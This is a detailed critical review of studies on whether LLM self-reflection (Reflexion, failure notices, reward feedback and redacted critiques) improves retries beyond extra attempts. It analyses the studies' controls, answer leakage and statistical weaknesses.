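Cost also affects the comparison. Blind retries are cheaper because each round of feedback lengthens the prompt, and Stechly and colleagues used this to justify allowing 25 of them. Potamitis and Arora gave each method the same budget in dollars and let it retry failed tasks until the money ran out. They tested GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B on Game of 24, HumanEval and HotPotQA. Retrying with ordinary step-by-step reasoning gave better results for the money than Reflexion on all three benchmarks.

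The reflections may still have been useful, since generating them uses budget that could have gone to more attempts. Potamitis and Arora expect Reflexion to overtake the simpler methods on HumanEval with a larger budget. They also acknowledge that their method needs a way to verify answers, which on HotPotQA means using the hidden correct answer.

### Scores in place of critiques

A score is another way to give feedback without a written critique. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) put all of a model's earlier answers in its prompt, each with a numerical reward, and asked it to try again. They call this in-context reinforcement learning because the model is supposed to learn from the rewards in its prompt while its weights stay fixed. In the main version, they alternated between asking for a completely different answer and asking for one that would earn a higher reward.

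On Game of 24, GPT-4.1 had 50 attempts at each of 100 puzzles. A puzzle counted as solved if any attempt was correct, so every method benefited from a perfect checker in the final scoring. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini attempted the second benchmark, ScienceWorld, a text simulation of science experiments with 30 tasks. Scores there are the average of the best result on each task, out of 100.

| Method | Game of 24 | ScienceWorld |
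|---|---|---|
| Blind retry, keeping the best result | 49% | 75 |
| Reflexion | 44% | 74 |
| Self-Refine | 47% | 83 |
| Earlier answers with rewards | 90% | 88 |

In Self-Refine, the model criticises and revises its own answers. Reflexion did no better than blind retries on either benchmark, while the answers with rewards did much better on Game of 24.

The rewards contain a diagnosis, so that result does not show that one is unnecessary. GPT-4.1 rated each step of its own answer by whether the remaining numbers could still make 24. In one printed attempt with 4, 9, 10 and 13, the first step, 10 − 4 = 6, gets the top rating of 3, and the next, 13 − 6 = 7, gets 0. The ratings correctly place the mistake at the second step, since (13 − 9) × 6 would have made 24. A single failure notice for the whole answer would not have shown which step was wrong.

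The methods also kept different amounts of history on ScienceWorld. Reflexion stored only its reflections, Self-Refine kept a summary of each attempt, and the new method kept the actions, observations and rewards. As in Mastermind, some of Reflexion's disadvantage may come from discarding the record of its attempts.

To test whether the rewards mattered, Song and colleagues set them all to zero but kept the earlier answers. In another condition, they removed the rewards and always asked for a different answer. They plot the results as curves and report that performance dropped without the rewards. The second condition did significantly worse than the full method, so asking for different answers cannot explain the whole gain.

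However, zero on the Game of 24 scale means that a step has made the solution impossible, so setting every reward to zero gives the model false feedback on its good steps. Shuffling the real rewards among the answers would be closer to swapping reflections. Song and colleagues did randomise reward labels in a separate analysis of Qwen3-32B, but they measured the model's attention to earlier answers, not the quality of its next one. About 29% of the attention components they examined responded to the labels, compared with 5% expected by chance. The model was therefore processing the numbers, but this does not show that using them improved its answers.

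In another experiment, GPT-4.1 mini had to reconstruct the abstracts of 30 papers that appeared after its training data ended, given only their titles. The reward measured how much of the real abstract's wording it reproduced. The method with rewards reached 0.59 after 200 rounds, compared with 0.46 for Reflexion and 0.44 for the best of 1,024 blind attempts. Each score gives the model a little information about the hidden abstract, so it can keep the wording that raises the score. The measure also tends to favour longer texts, which may account for some of the gain.

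### Blind retries and Reflexion on newer models

Bai, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *VRL-Bench*, ran a much closer test of Reflexion, using three recent models on WebShop and on MiniWoB, a collection of small web tasks such as filling in forms. Each agent had up to six trials and stopped at its first success. Blind retry and Reflexion shared the same first trial, so any difference between them arose in later trials.

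| Benchmark and model | Failed first trial | Solved later by blind retry | Solved later with Reflexion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniWoB, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 157 of 640 | 76 | 86 |
| MiniWoB, GPT-5.4 nano | 245 of 640 | 133 | 155 |
| MiniWoB, GLM-4.7-FlashX | 241 of 640 | 129 | 121 |
| WebShop, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 61 of 100 | 6 | 12 |
| WebShop, GPT-5.4 nano | 72 of 100 | 11 | 27 |
| WebShop, GLM-4.7-FlashX | 67 of 100 | 17 | 13 |

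Retrying without a critique recovered about half of the failures on MiniWoB but far fewer on WebShop. Each MiniWoB trial used a new example of the same kind of task, so a retry could also succeed because the new example was easier.

Reflexion beat blind retry in four of the six comparisons and did worse in the other two, both with GLM-4.7-FlashX. The only clear difference from zero is a 16-point gain on WebShop with GPT-5.4 nano (95% interval 8 to 25). Reflexion can therefore help on WebShop, where Shinn and colleagues had abandoned it, but the benefit depends on the model.

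The reflecting agents also took more actions per trial on WebShop. Dividing the average number of actions by the average number of trials gives about six for GPT-5.4 nano with Reflexion and fewer than four with blind retry. The other two models show the same pattern. The reflections may have led the agents to look at more products before buying, and a generic reflection could contain the same advice.

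Bai and colleagues also returned to two benchmarks from the original Reflexion paper, using GPT-4o-mini.

| Benchmark | First trial | Final score, blind retry | Final score, Reflexion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, six trials | 56.7% | 74.6% | 76.1% |
| HotPotQA, five trials | 36% | 50% | 49% |

On ALFWorld, Reflexion reached its final score by the third trial, when blind retry was at 67.2%, and solved no more tasks after that. By the sixth trial, blind retry had almost caught up. On HotPotQA, blind retries recovered 14 questions, whereas in the original experiment they recovered none. A comparison between reflection and retrying can therefore change with both the model and the number of attempts allowed.

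In further runs, the software randomly showed or hid the stored reflections before each new trial. The agent exactly repeated an earlier failed series of actions in an estimated 37.6% of ALFWorld trials with reflections hidden and 10.9% with them shown. On HotPotQA the rates were 20.0% and 4.9%. No exact repeat succeeded in any run. Reflections may therefore help partly by making the agent do something different. A swapped reflection or even irrelevant text might have the same effect, but Bai and colleagues did not test either.

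Avoiding repetition was rarely enough, since only 19.5% of later trials with a new series of actions succeeded on ALFWorld and 6.0% on HotPotQA. Reflexion solved 15 ALFWorld tasks that blind retry missed, and blind retry solved 13 that Reflexion missed. Bai and colleagues take this as evidence that reflection can keep an agent from finding other solutions. But two runs of blind retry would also solve somewhat different tasks by chance, and without a second blind retry run for comparison, it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from the reflections.

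The paper's own method, VEX², asks the model to review all its failures, list several strategies and divide the remaining trials among them. It scored higher than blind retry in all six main comparisons, by 1.6 to 17 points, and four of the six 95% intervals exclude zero. This is better evidence that a record of failures can help beyond extra attempts alone. The prompt also includes general instructions and three worked examples of how to plan the next trial, so some of the gain could come from advice that would fit any task.

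## Telling a model only that its answer was wrong

If a reflection helps a model no more than a failure notice does, its content has added nothing. Renze and Guven compared the two on multiple-choice questions, where knowing that an answer was wrong also rules out one of the options. *Illusions of reflection* (Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis, 2025) compared them on a writing task with explicit rules, where rejecting one attempt leaves countless others.

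### Nine models retake ten exams

Renze and Guven drew 100 questions from each of ten multiple-choice exams in science, medicine, mathematics, logic, common sense, English and law. Three of the exams came from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. Nine models answered all 1,000 questions at a temperature of 0. Their accuracy ranged from 30% for Llama 2 7B to 79% for Claude 3 Opus.

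For each missed question, the model received its own reasoning, its wrong answer and the correct one. It then wrote a reflection with five parts: an explanation of the mistake, keywords for the type of error, a worked solution, instructions for solving the problem and general advice for similar problems. Software blanked out the answers, and some arms of the experiment each got one part. One arm got only a notice that the answer was wrong, which Renze and Guven call "Retry", although it is not a blind retry. Another got all five parts, and a final arm got them with the answers left in, as an upper bound.

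The printed prompt for the second attempt includes a notice that the model previously answered the question incorrectly, whichever reflection follows. Every arm therefore received this notice, and the gain over the notice alone measures the effect of the added text. The averages, gains and recovery rates below are calculated from the accuracies reported for each model.

| What the model read before retrying | GPT-4 accuracy | Gain over notice | Nine-model average | Gain over notice | Missed questions recovered, all models |
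|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (First attempt) | 78.6% | – | 62.0% | – | – |
| Failure notice | 82.7% | – | 69.6% | – | 20% |
| Keywords | 83.2% | 0.5 | 71.3% | 1.6 | 24% |
| Advice | 84.0% | 1.3 | 71.6% | 2.0 | 25% |
| Instructions | 84.9% | 2.2 | 72.1% | 2.5 | 27% |
| Explanation | 87.6% | 4.9 | 76.1% | 6.5 | 37% |
| Solution | 92.5% | 9.8 | 78.0% | 8.4 | 42% |
| All parts | 93.2% | 10.5 | 79.6% | 10.0 | 46% |
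| All parts, answers left in | 97.1% | 14.4 | 87.7% | 18.0 | 68% |

Telling the model only that its answer was wrong added 7.6 points on average, more than two-fifths of what the complete redacted reflection added. Keywords, advice and instructions contributed little beyond that.

The advice arm is close to a generic reflection. In the printed example, the advice is to read the question carefully, break the problem into steps and double-check the answer. Its average gain of 2.0 points over the notice comes mostly from Llama 2 70B, which gained 11.0. The other eight models gained less than one point on average. Differences that small are hard to interpret because failed model calls may have shifted some scores by as much as 2.8 points.

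Renze and Guven found that every arm scored significantly higher than the first attempt with every model (p < 0.001), but the design made this very likely. The models retried only the questions they had missed, so no score could fall, and recovering 13 questions was enough to reach that level of significance. The reported tests don't compare the richer arms with the notice. For GPT-4, the solution arm recovered 139 questions and the notice 41, a gap far too large to be due to chance. The keywords arm recovered 46, and its difference from the notice could easily be due to chance.

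Giving the notice only after wrong answers also protects the correct ones. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked GPT-3.5 to review all its answers to a set of common-sense questions without telling it which were wrong. Its accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round. When they used the answer key to have it retry only the questions it had got wrong, its accuracy instead rose from 75.8% to 89.7% after two rounds.

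### How much elimination can explain

After one wrong answer to a question with n options, a random guess among the remaining options succeeds with probability 1/(n − 1). With four options, the chance rises from 1/4 to 1/3. This elimination effect requires no understanding of the question or the mistake.

If a model gets a fraction x of the questions right at first, eliminating the failed option and guessing among the rest raises its expected accuracy to

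x + (1 − x)/(n − 1).

For the nine models together, x is 0.62. The formula gives 74.7% if every question has four options and 71.5% if every question has five. The exams include both kinds, and the models reached only 69.6% with the notice. Random guessing among the remaining options would therefore have scored higher, so eliminating the wrong answer could account for the notice's whole gain.

That doesn't prove the models were eliminating options. The printed prompt did not show them their earlier choice, so they had to work out which option had failed. A model might arrive at option D again and, having been told that its last answer was wrong, pick something else. It might also choose D again, which is likely at a temperature of 0.

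The share of missed questions that a model recovers equals the share on which it changes its answer, multiplied by the chance that the new answer is right. After the notice, the models recovered 20% of the questions they had missed. With four options, they could have done this by changing 60% of their answers and picking at random from the three remaining options. They could also have changed 30% and been right two-thirds of the time, which would suggest real reconsideration. The accuracies alone don't show which happened.

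GPT-4's results on the individual exams are more informative. On the SAT mathematics exam, an American college admission test with four options per question, GPT-4 corrected nine of the ten questions it had missed after the notice that its answer was wrong. Random guessing among the three remaining options would do that well about once in 2,800 tries, or once in 280 after allowing for the fact that this exam was picked as the most striking of ten. GPT-4 could probably solve these problems and had made slips. On this exam, it did no better with any of the redacted reflections than with the notice, and even with the worked solution it scored one question lower.

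On the other nine exams, GPT-4 corrected 32 of its 204 missed questions, or 16%, after the notice. Guessing among the remaining options would have corrected between 51 and 68. The largest gain in percentage points, from 33% to 45%, came on the LSAT's analytical reasoning exam, which consists of logic puzzles with five options. GPT-4 corrected 12 of the 67 questions it had missed on that exam, while guessing would have corrected about 17.

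A model can also use its original ranking of the options to choose again. Suppose it assigns the four options probabilities of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%, and these estimates are accurate. Once told that its first choice is wrong, it should give the second option a probability of 0.30/0.50, or 60%. It can make this switch without diagnosing its error, so recovering more than a third of the missed questions does not prove that it understood why it was wrong.

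Huang and colleagues used random elimination as a baseline for self-correction in the first version of their paper. Their common-sense questions had five options, so after a wrong answer, two random guesses from the remaining four, without repetition, correct half of the failures on average (1/4 on the first guess, plus 3/4 × 1/3 on the second). This raises GPT-3.5 from 75.8% to 87.9% and GPT-4 from 82.0% to 91.0%. With written feedback and two rounds of correction, GPT-3.5 reached 89.7%, slightly above the baseline, while GPT-4 reached 85.5%, 5.5 points below it.

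### Notices with and without a list of options

If elimination explains much of the notice's effect, the notice should help less when the model has to produce its own answer. Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026), in *More Yap Less Meaning*, tested eight small models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on multiple-choice and open-ended questions. A notice raised accuracy by 2.45 points on average. Averaging their results by format gives a gain of 0.9 points on two sets of math word problems and 3.7 points on three multiple-choice sets. Gemma-2-2B gained 13.9 points on LSAT puzzles but only 0.2 on one word-problem set.

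This pattern fits elimination, though the question sets also differ in how much room they leave for improvement. The notice also included an instruction to return only a final answer, which may have hurt the models' performance on word problems that require several steps.

In one of the three multiple-choice sets, the model judges whether a sentence about sport is plausible. There are only two possible answers, so telling the model that its answer was wrong reveals the correct one. Even so, the models gained an average of only 4.8 points on this set. The stronger models may have had few errors left to correct.

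Even large models don't always rule out options they have been told are wrong. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models up to ten attempts at each question, with all earlier answers and feedback in the prompt. In one condition, the only feedback was "The answer is wrong!" GPQA's difficult science questions have four options each, so a model that never repeated an answer would get every question right by its fourth attempt. Llama-4-Maverick was still at about 86% after its last attempt. Jiang and colleagues found that on other multiple-choice sets, models often kept returning to one or two options that had already failed.

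They then left the elimination to software, which drew 25 answers at a time, discarded any that had already failed and chose one of the rest at random. Scores were higher than with varied answers drawn without this filter. Training may achieve something similar, since *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports accuracy gains of up to 14% over several turns after training with only a request to try again as feedback.

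Jiang and colleagues also found that detailed feedback helped more than the notice alone. When GPT-4.1 mini wrote critiques after seeing the correct answer, Llama-4-Maverick reached 96.5% on GPQA, 10.6 points higher than with the notice. On AIME, a mathematics competition that isn't multiple choice, it reached 73.3%, a gain of 26.7 points. Elimination can't help much on AIME, so the critiques must have supplied something the notice lacked, perhaps a diagnosis or part of the solution.

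### Answers that survive redaction

Renze and Guven's solution arm has the same problem. The printed example asks for the number of letters in a city's name multiplied by the number in its state's name. The city is Ames and the state is Iowa, so the answer is 16. The worked solution says that each name has four letters, then multiplies four by four. After the software blanks out "16", the model only has to do that multiplication.

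The instructions for the same problem tell the model to count the letters in each name and multiply the two numbers, but they don't give the counts. Both the instructions and the solution are specific to this question, but only the solution includes intermediate results. Across the nine models, the solution arm scored 8.4 points higher than the notice arm, and the instructions arm scored 2.5 points higher than the notice arm. The 5.9-point gap gives a rough idea of how much the models gained from reading results they would otherwise have had to work out.

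A worked solution can also teach a method, so not all of this gap is leakage in the strict sense. But the model wrote the solution after seeing the correct answer, which an agent told only that it failed would not have. On the LSAT puzzles, GPT-4 scored 76% with the solution, 48% with the instructions and 45% with the notice. This exam accounts for 31 of the 98 additional questions GPT-4 answered correctly with the solution.

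The explanations also benefit from the answer key. In the example, the model writes that it had the right city and state but made a mistake in the arithmetic, which it could not have been sure of without knowing that 16 was correct. An explanation can also reveal which option failed by reminding the model of its original reasoning. Some of the 6.5 points that explanations added to the notice may therefore come from making it easier to eliminate that option.

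Redaction can also remove too much. Renze and Guven acknowledge that their software often deleted harmless text, which could have made some reflections less useful. This may have happened to Gemini 1.5 Pro. It scored 81.3% when told only that its answer was wrong and between 80.4% and 82.4% with every kind of redacted reflection, but 97.2% when the answers were left in. Either the deletions weakened its reflections or the model gained almost nothing from reflecting except the answer.

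At the other extreme, Llama 2 7B scored only 49.5% with the correct answers in its prompt. It recovered 28% of the questions it had missed, compared with 11% when told only that its answers were wrong. A model that often fails to copy an answer from its prompt is unlikely to benefit much from even a good diagnosis, so its small gains from redacted reflections are weak evidence about the quality of those reflections.

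Igitkhanian and Arakelyan guarded more strictly against leaking the answer. Their models also saw the correct answer, but could write hints of at most three sentences and were not allowed to compute the final result. If a hint contained the answer, the model had to rewrite it, and after three failed attempts the software masked the answer. These hints raised accuracy by 4.4 points on average, about two points more than telling the model only that its answer was wrong.

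That comparison does not isolate the effect of the diagnosis, because the hints had to read like neutral background information and could not mention an earlier mistake. The hint arm therefore provided task-specific content without telling the model it had failed, and the notice arm did the opposite. The two averages also cover different combinations of models and question sets. An arm with both the notice and the hint would show whether their effects add together.

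### Writing trick questions under explicit rules

Weatherhead and colleagues chose a task with no answer key to leak. They asked eight models to write questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test, a psychological test of trick questions. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, though the tempting answer is 10.

Each of the 64 sessions required four questions. In half of them, the model had to invent the questions, and in the other half it had to find existing trick questions that were not already in the test. Each question had to be clear, have a single correct answer and a tempting wrong one, and not require much mathematics. Copying a published test question, or changing it only superficially, broke the rules.

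Three language models judged each question, which failed if any of them found a fault. All three were also among the eight models being tested. Two graduate students checked a fifth of the questions, and their final labels agreed only moderately with the judges' (κ = 0.54, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Some apparent failures and repairs may therefore be judging errors.

On the first attempt, 59 of the 256 questions were valid. For each failure, the model then wrote keywords, an explanation and instructions for avoiding it. It retried the failed questions separately with each of these texts. In another arm, the failure notice, it received only a request to replace the failed questions.

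Reflection raised the share of valid questions by 0.216 (95% interval 0.199 to 0.232), or a little under one question in each set of four. This averages over all four arms, including the notice arm, so it does not measure how much reflection adds to the notice alone. As in the exam experiment, the score could not fall.

The failures reported in each arm are enough to reconstruct the results, assuming every arm retried all 197 failed questions. The average gain implied by these counts is also 0.216.

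| Arm | Repaired | Same kind of fault again | Different fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure notice | 54 (27%) | 127 | 16 |
| Keywords | 51 (26%) | 122 | 24 |
| Instructions | 47 (24%) | 127 | 23 |
| Explanation | 69 (35%) | 108 | 20 |

The notice repaired slightly more questions than the keywords or the instructions, but Weatherhead and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between it and either one. Explanations produced significantly larger gains overall than the other arms, and repaired 15 more questions than the notice, or about one more in every four sessions.

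In six of the eight models, the contrasts between explanations and the other arms were not significant. Each model had only eight sessions, so a real advantage of this size could easily have gone undetected. Explanations may still have helped those six models, but it is unclear whether the overall advantage holds widely or comes from a few models.

Because the models sampled at their default temperatures, the first-attempt success rate roughly estimates how often a blind retry would succeed. If each failed question had the original 23% chance of success on a second draw, blind retries would correct about 45 of the 197. With the notice, the models corrected 54. The notice may therefore add little beyond another draw, although 45 is an upper limit for blind retries, as in the calculation for the physics puzzles.

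In the version of the task where the models invented questions, the second attempt repaired an average of about 13% of the failures, less than the 17% success rate of the first attempt. In the version where they searched for existing questions, it repaired about 44%, compared with a first success rate of 29%, so something in the second prompt helped. The number of well-known riddles is limited, so rejecting a few may have pushed the models towards the rest. The second prompt also repeated the rules, which could have helped without any diagnosis of the error.

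Weatherhead and colleagues report that models marketed for extended reasoning gained less from reflection than the others did, 0.036 compared with 0.111. Both figures are well below the overall gain of 0.216, so they can't both be ordinary averages of the same results. The paper's scores for individual models give an average gain of about 0.216 for both groups.

### Breaking the same rule twice

If a diagnosis works, the model should at least avoid repeating the fault it has just described. Of the 567 second attempts that failed, 85.4% had the same kind of fault as before. In one case, o4-mini proposed a riddle about doubling lily pads, reasoning that it was not part of the test, although it is one of the test's original questions. On the second attempt, the model proposed the same riddle with the same argument.

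Some repetition is expected by chance because a few faults, especially copying, were very common. To estimate how much, Weatherhead and colleagues shuffled the second attempts' faults 10,000 times among attempts at the same version of the task in the same arm. The shuffled faults matched the original ones 74.7% of the time (95% interval 72.1% to 77.3%). The observed rate was 10.7 points higher, or about 60 of the 567 attempts.

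Weatherhead and colleagues conclude that the gains come largely from having another chance to produce a valid question, not from detecting and repairing errors. The similar results for the notice, keywords and instructions support this. The repetition rate is weaker support because it leaves out every attempt that succeeded, including any in which a reflection fixed the fault. Of all 788 second attempts, 61% repeated the fault, 28% succeeded and 11% had a different fault.

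Repetition above chance doesn't show that reflecting made the models more likely to repeat themselves, either. The shuffle mixed attempts by different models. If one model tends to copy and another tends to write questions with too much algebra, each will repeat its own fault more often than the shuffle predicts, with or without a reflection. It is more useful to compare the arms. After the notice, 127 of the 197 attempts repeated the fault, the same number as after instructions, while explanations reduced the number to 108.

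### The controls missing from both experiments

Neither experiment included a swapped reflection, irrelevant text or a blind retry. At a temperature of 0, a blind retry in the exam experiment would mostly have reproduced the original answers, but even an irrelevant sentence could have changed some of them. The notice's 7.6 points therefore combine the effect of the failure signal with the effect of changing the prompt at all.

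The exam experiment has no generic reflection. Its advice arm partly makes up for this, but the model wrote the advice after seeing both the question and the correct answer. One item in the printed example is a reminder that finding a product means multiplying, not adding. This would fit many other problems, but it also corrects a mistake someone could make on this one.

As with Reflexion, the reflections needed for a swap already existed, because the nine models wrote one for each of the 3,421 questions they missed. Swapping explanations between questions from the same exam would also have kept the subject the same. In the writing task, the swap would have to pair sessions with different faults, because an explanation of why one model's riddle was a copy would apply equally to another model's copied riddle.

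## Agents that write irrelevant reflections about their own failures

An agent may write and then read a critique of the wrong task, even if no experimenter swaps the text. *Honest Lying* reports that a Reflexion agent stayed stuck in 16 ALFWorld environments. The agent wrote 121 reflections there, and none named the object that the task was about.

The 16 stuck environments come from a set of 50, in logs that Shinn and colleagues published with their code. The agent in these logs ran on GPT-3.5. The main ALFWorld experiment used GPT-3 and left only four tasks unsolved, so the logs appear to come from a different, weaker run.

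### How a false diagnosis takes hold

The researchers call the problem memory confabulation. In psychology, confabulation means sincerely reporting a false memory, with no intent to deceive.

Irrelevant reflections start with a lack of evidence about why the agent failed. ALFWorld returns "Nothing happens" after a failed command, whether the agent is in the wrong place, has worded the command badly or isn't holding the object. At the end of the trial, the agent learns only that it failed. Shinn and colleagues acknowledge that a useful reflection requires working out which of many actions caused the failure.

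The reflection prompt asks for a new plan "that accounts for your mistake". This assumes that the model has found the mistake, but a model that hasn't can still write a plausible plan. Suppose the task is to put a clean plate in the fridge. The agent might write that it failed to find the mug because it skipped the cabinets, and plan to search the cabinets first.

The code that Shinn and colleagues released then puts the reflection in the next trial's prompt, under a heading that presents it as memory for the current task, and shows it to the model again when the model writes its next reflection. The memory holds only the last three reflections, but a false claim can last longer if each new reflection copies it from an older one. The code does not compare a reflection with the task or discard one because it failed.

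The prompt still contains the correct task on every trial, so the agent reads an instruction about a plate and a memory about a mug. *Honest Lying* argues that the agent often follows the memory instead of the instruction. A survey of agent memory, *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), calls self-reinforcing error the central risk of storing reflections and warns that the damage grows the longer an agent uses them.

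When Ozer, Wang and colleagues (2025) replicated Reflexion on HotPotQA and HumanEval in *MAR*, the reflections often restated the faulty reasoning or defended it with more faulty reasoning. On HumanEval, the agent repeated the same indexing mistakes across attempts. Reflexion still raised the HotPotQA score from 32% to 44%, so it can improve the overall score even when its reflections on some questions are bad.

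Part of the trouble on HotPotQA came from the evaluator, which requires an exact match with the stored answer and often rejected correct answers over punctuation or a synonym. When that happened, the agent had to explain a mistake it had not made.

Ozer and colleagues replaced the single reflection with a debate between several critics with different personas and a judge that wrote up the result. With GPT-3.5, this raised HotPotQA from 44% to 47% and HumanEval from 76.4% to 82.6%. The HotPotQA gain is three questions in 100. The debate adds many model calls, so the scores don't show whether the new reflections were more accurate.

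A count of zero in 121 is extreme enough to suggest that the ALFWorld result may come from a mix-up in matching reflections to environments. The code stores each reflection by its environment's position in a list. If the order of that list changed between trials, the agent would receive reflections about other rooms. If it changed between the logs and the task files, the analysis would pair accurate reflections with the wrong tasks. GPT-4o-mini later named the correct object in all 142 of its reflections on the same 16 environments, which could be because a stronger model avoids the error or because a new run avoided a mix-up. Each log includes its task, so comparing that task with the reflection written from the log would show which explanation is correct.

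### Two environments with the memory switched off

*Honest Lying* tests whether the false memories did harm by comparing the agent with a version that had no memory. Two of the 16 environments took 7 and 8 trials with memory, but only one trial each without it. The paper presents this as causal evidence that stored reflections can be harmful, but acknowledges that two environments give little statistical power.

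The comparison is weaker than it looks because a Reflexion agent starts with an empty memory, so its first trial also runs without reflections. In both environments, the standard agent failed that first trial, while the agent with its memory switched off passed. Neither agent had any reflections at that point, so the difference must come from chance or from some other difference between the runs.

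The reflections might explain the run of failures that followed, five in one environment and six in the other, but so could chance. If memory had no effect and the agent had a one-in-three chance of solving an environment on any trial, it would fail six times in a row about 9% of the time. Among 20 such environments, about two would look stuck. If a researcher then reran those two without memory, the agent would have a one-in-nine chance of solving both on the first trial.

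This is a concern because the researchers chose these environments for the agent's poor results with memory, and the worst results tend to look better on a rerun even if nothing has changed.

Repeated runs would give much stronger evidence. If the agent without memory solved each of the two environments in 15 of 20 fresh attempts, its chance of failing any one attempt would be about a quarter, and its chance of failing 11 in a row would be less than one in a million. The reflections, or something else that changed after the first trial, would then have to be responsible for the repeated failures.

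The reported figures are also hard to reconcile. *Honest Lying* says that the two environments "require 7-8 trials" with memory, which implies that the agent eventually succeeded. But its results table lists none of the 16 as solved with standard memory. The 7 and 8 may instead be the lengths of runs that never succeeded, in which case the true delay could be longer.

Switching off the memory let the agent solve at most two of the 16 environments. The other 14 remained unsolved, so false reflections can't be the only thing that kept the agent stuck.

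### Repetition and the length of a run

The researchers found the stuck environments by computing a reflection repetition rate from the logs. This rate measures how often an agent reuses the same incorrect reflective content in later trials. Reported scores range from 0 (no repetition) to 1, and the 16 stuck environments averaged 0.64.

The rate correlated strongly with the number of trials needed to solve a task (r = 0.808). Repeating a false diagnosis may delay success, but part of the correlation may come from how the rate is calculated. An agent that succeeds on its first trial writes no reflections, and one that succeeds on its second writes only one, so neither can repeat a diagnosis. Both score 0, even if they would have repeated one in a longer run.

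An invented example with 50 environments shows how much this can matter. The agent solves 15 on the first trial, 10 on the second and 9 on the fourth, and fails the other 16 in all ten trials. The 25 environments solved by the second trial score 0 for repetition because no repetition was possible. Suppose each of the other 25 scores 0.6, whether it took four trials or ten. The correlation between repetition and number of trials is then 0.84, even though the agent repeats itself at the same rate wherever it can.

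Difficulty can also produce the correlation. In a hard environment, the agent fails in the same way many times, and similar failures lead to similar reflections. The repetition would then result from the agent being stuck. A fairer test would use only environments that the agent failed at least three times, score the first three reflections for repetition, and check whether that score predicts how much longer the agent takes.

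Repetition and error are separate problems, so a high repetition rate is not enough to identify a false reflection. All of GPT-4o-mini's reflections named the right object, yet its repetition rate was 0.53, not far below the older model's 0.64.

### Taking the failure from the log

The proposed repair moves part of the diagnosis from the language model to a simple program. The program searches the log for actions that got the response "Nothing happens" and for identical actions repeated in a loop, then lists each one with the environment's reply. The model must then explain each failure in one sentence, without inventing its own interpretation, and write a step-by-step plan that avoids it.

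| Agent in the 16 stuck environments | Reflections naming the right object | Repetition rate | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, standard reflections | 0% | 0.64 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5, no memory | – | – | 2 |
| GPT-3.5, program-extracted failures | 86% | 0.10 | 3 |
| GPT-4o-mini, standard reflections | 100% | 0.53 | 2 |

The new prompt nearly guarantees the rise from 0% to 86%. The program copies the task from the log and prints it at the top, and the prompt includes an instruction to name the exact objects and locations. A model could satisfy the measure by copying the object's name without identifying why it failed. The new prompt also removes the analysis from earlier plans, which may stop old errors from spreading. Testing the original prompt with only the task line added would show whether the extracted failures contributed anything.

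Success improved much less. The repaired agent solved three of the 16 environments, compared with none using standard reflections and two with no memory. One extra environment is no evidence that the new reflections are better than no memory. They may only have removed any harm done by the old ones.

An agent that names the object still has to find it, use commands that the simulator accepts and carry out the steps in order. All 13 environments that stayed unsolved required the agent to pick something up and move it, and neither a better memory nor a stronger model solved them. *Honest Lying* concludes that the obstacle in these environments was the agent's limited ability to act.

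The figures are also evidence that repetition wasn't the main obstacle. If the average of 0.10 covers all 16 environments, the 13 unsolved ones averaged at most about 0.12, so the agent still failed in them even though it had almost stopped repeating its diagnoses.

GPT-4o-mini's failures show that a reflection can be right about the object but useless for the task. In one environment, the task was a household chore in a particular room, but the model wrote numbered reflections beginning "Clarify Task Requirements" and "Verify Command Syntax". These were close to generic, since the headings would suit almost any task. They also did damage, because the agent began issuing lines of its plan as actions, and the simulator returned "Nothing happens" each time. This continued for nine trials.

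Under the repaired prompt, the same model instead kept trying invalid commands for 47 steps. For example, it typed "check shelf 1 for book", which names a sensible object and place but isn't a valid command. The simulator would have accepted "go to shelf 1".

The program catches rejected and repeated actions, but it can miss a bad plan made up entirely of valid ones. An agent that searches every drawer except the right one may never see "Nothing happens", so the program would have no failure to report. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* suggests a related safeguard, which requires a stored claim such as "API X is unreliable" to cite three concrete failures. This would make baseless claims harder to store, but an agent could still misread the cause of real failures.

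### Four programming problems

HumanEval gives an agent more information about its failures than ALFWorld does, since a failed test shows which check the program did not pass. *Honest Lying* still found that the agent got stuck with vague or wrong diagnoses on four of 23 problems (17%), compared with 32% of the ALFWorld environments. The lower rate is consistent with detailed feedback preventing false diagnoses, but the samples are small and the tasks have little in common.

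| Problem | Solved: standard → extracted | Repetition rate: standard → extracted | Reflections naming the error after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | No → no | 0.50 → 0.75 | 9 of 9 |
| 77 | Yes → no | 0.50 → 1.00 | 9 of 9 |
| 84 | No → yes | 0.75 → 0.00 | None written |
| 87 | Yes → yes | 0.62 → 0.00 | None written |

The repair left the number of solved problems at two. It lowered the average repetition rate from 0.59 to 0.44 and raised the share of reflections that mentioned the test error from 0% to 100%.

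The results for individual problems make both changes look doubtful. On problems 84 and 87, the agent wrote no reflections after the repair, so it seems to have solved them on its first trial, before the extracted feedback could reach it. Their repetition rates are 0 because there was nothing to repeat. On the two problems where the agent used the new feedback, every reflection named the error, but repetition went up and the agent solved neither problem. It had been able to solve one of them, problem 77, with the original reflections.

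With only two problems, this could be chance, but it is a clear example of a reflection that includes a fact without leading to a fix. A message that a test expected 4 and got 5 gives a symptom, and the model still has to work out which line of the program caused it.

### Checking that a matched reflection is accurate

In a swap experiment, the matched condition is supposed to contain a diagnosis of the failed attempt. The stuck ALFWorld agent shows that a reflection can come from the right attempt and appear under the right heading but be about something else. If the experimenter replaced that reflection with one from another room, both conditions would contain an irrelevant critique, so equal scores would not be evidence that an accurate diagnosis is worthless.

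False reflections can hide a real benefit even when they are only part of the sample. Let *a* be the share of matched reflections that are accurate, and *g* the gain from an accurate reflection over a swapped one. If the false reflections do no better than swapped ones, the expected difference between the conditions is *a* × *g*. With *a* = 0.3 and *g* = 15 percentage points, that difference is only 4.5 points, which a test on 100 tasks could easily fail to detect.

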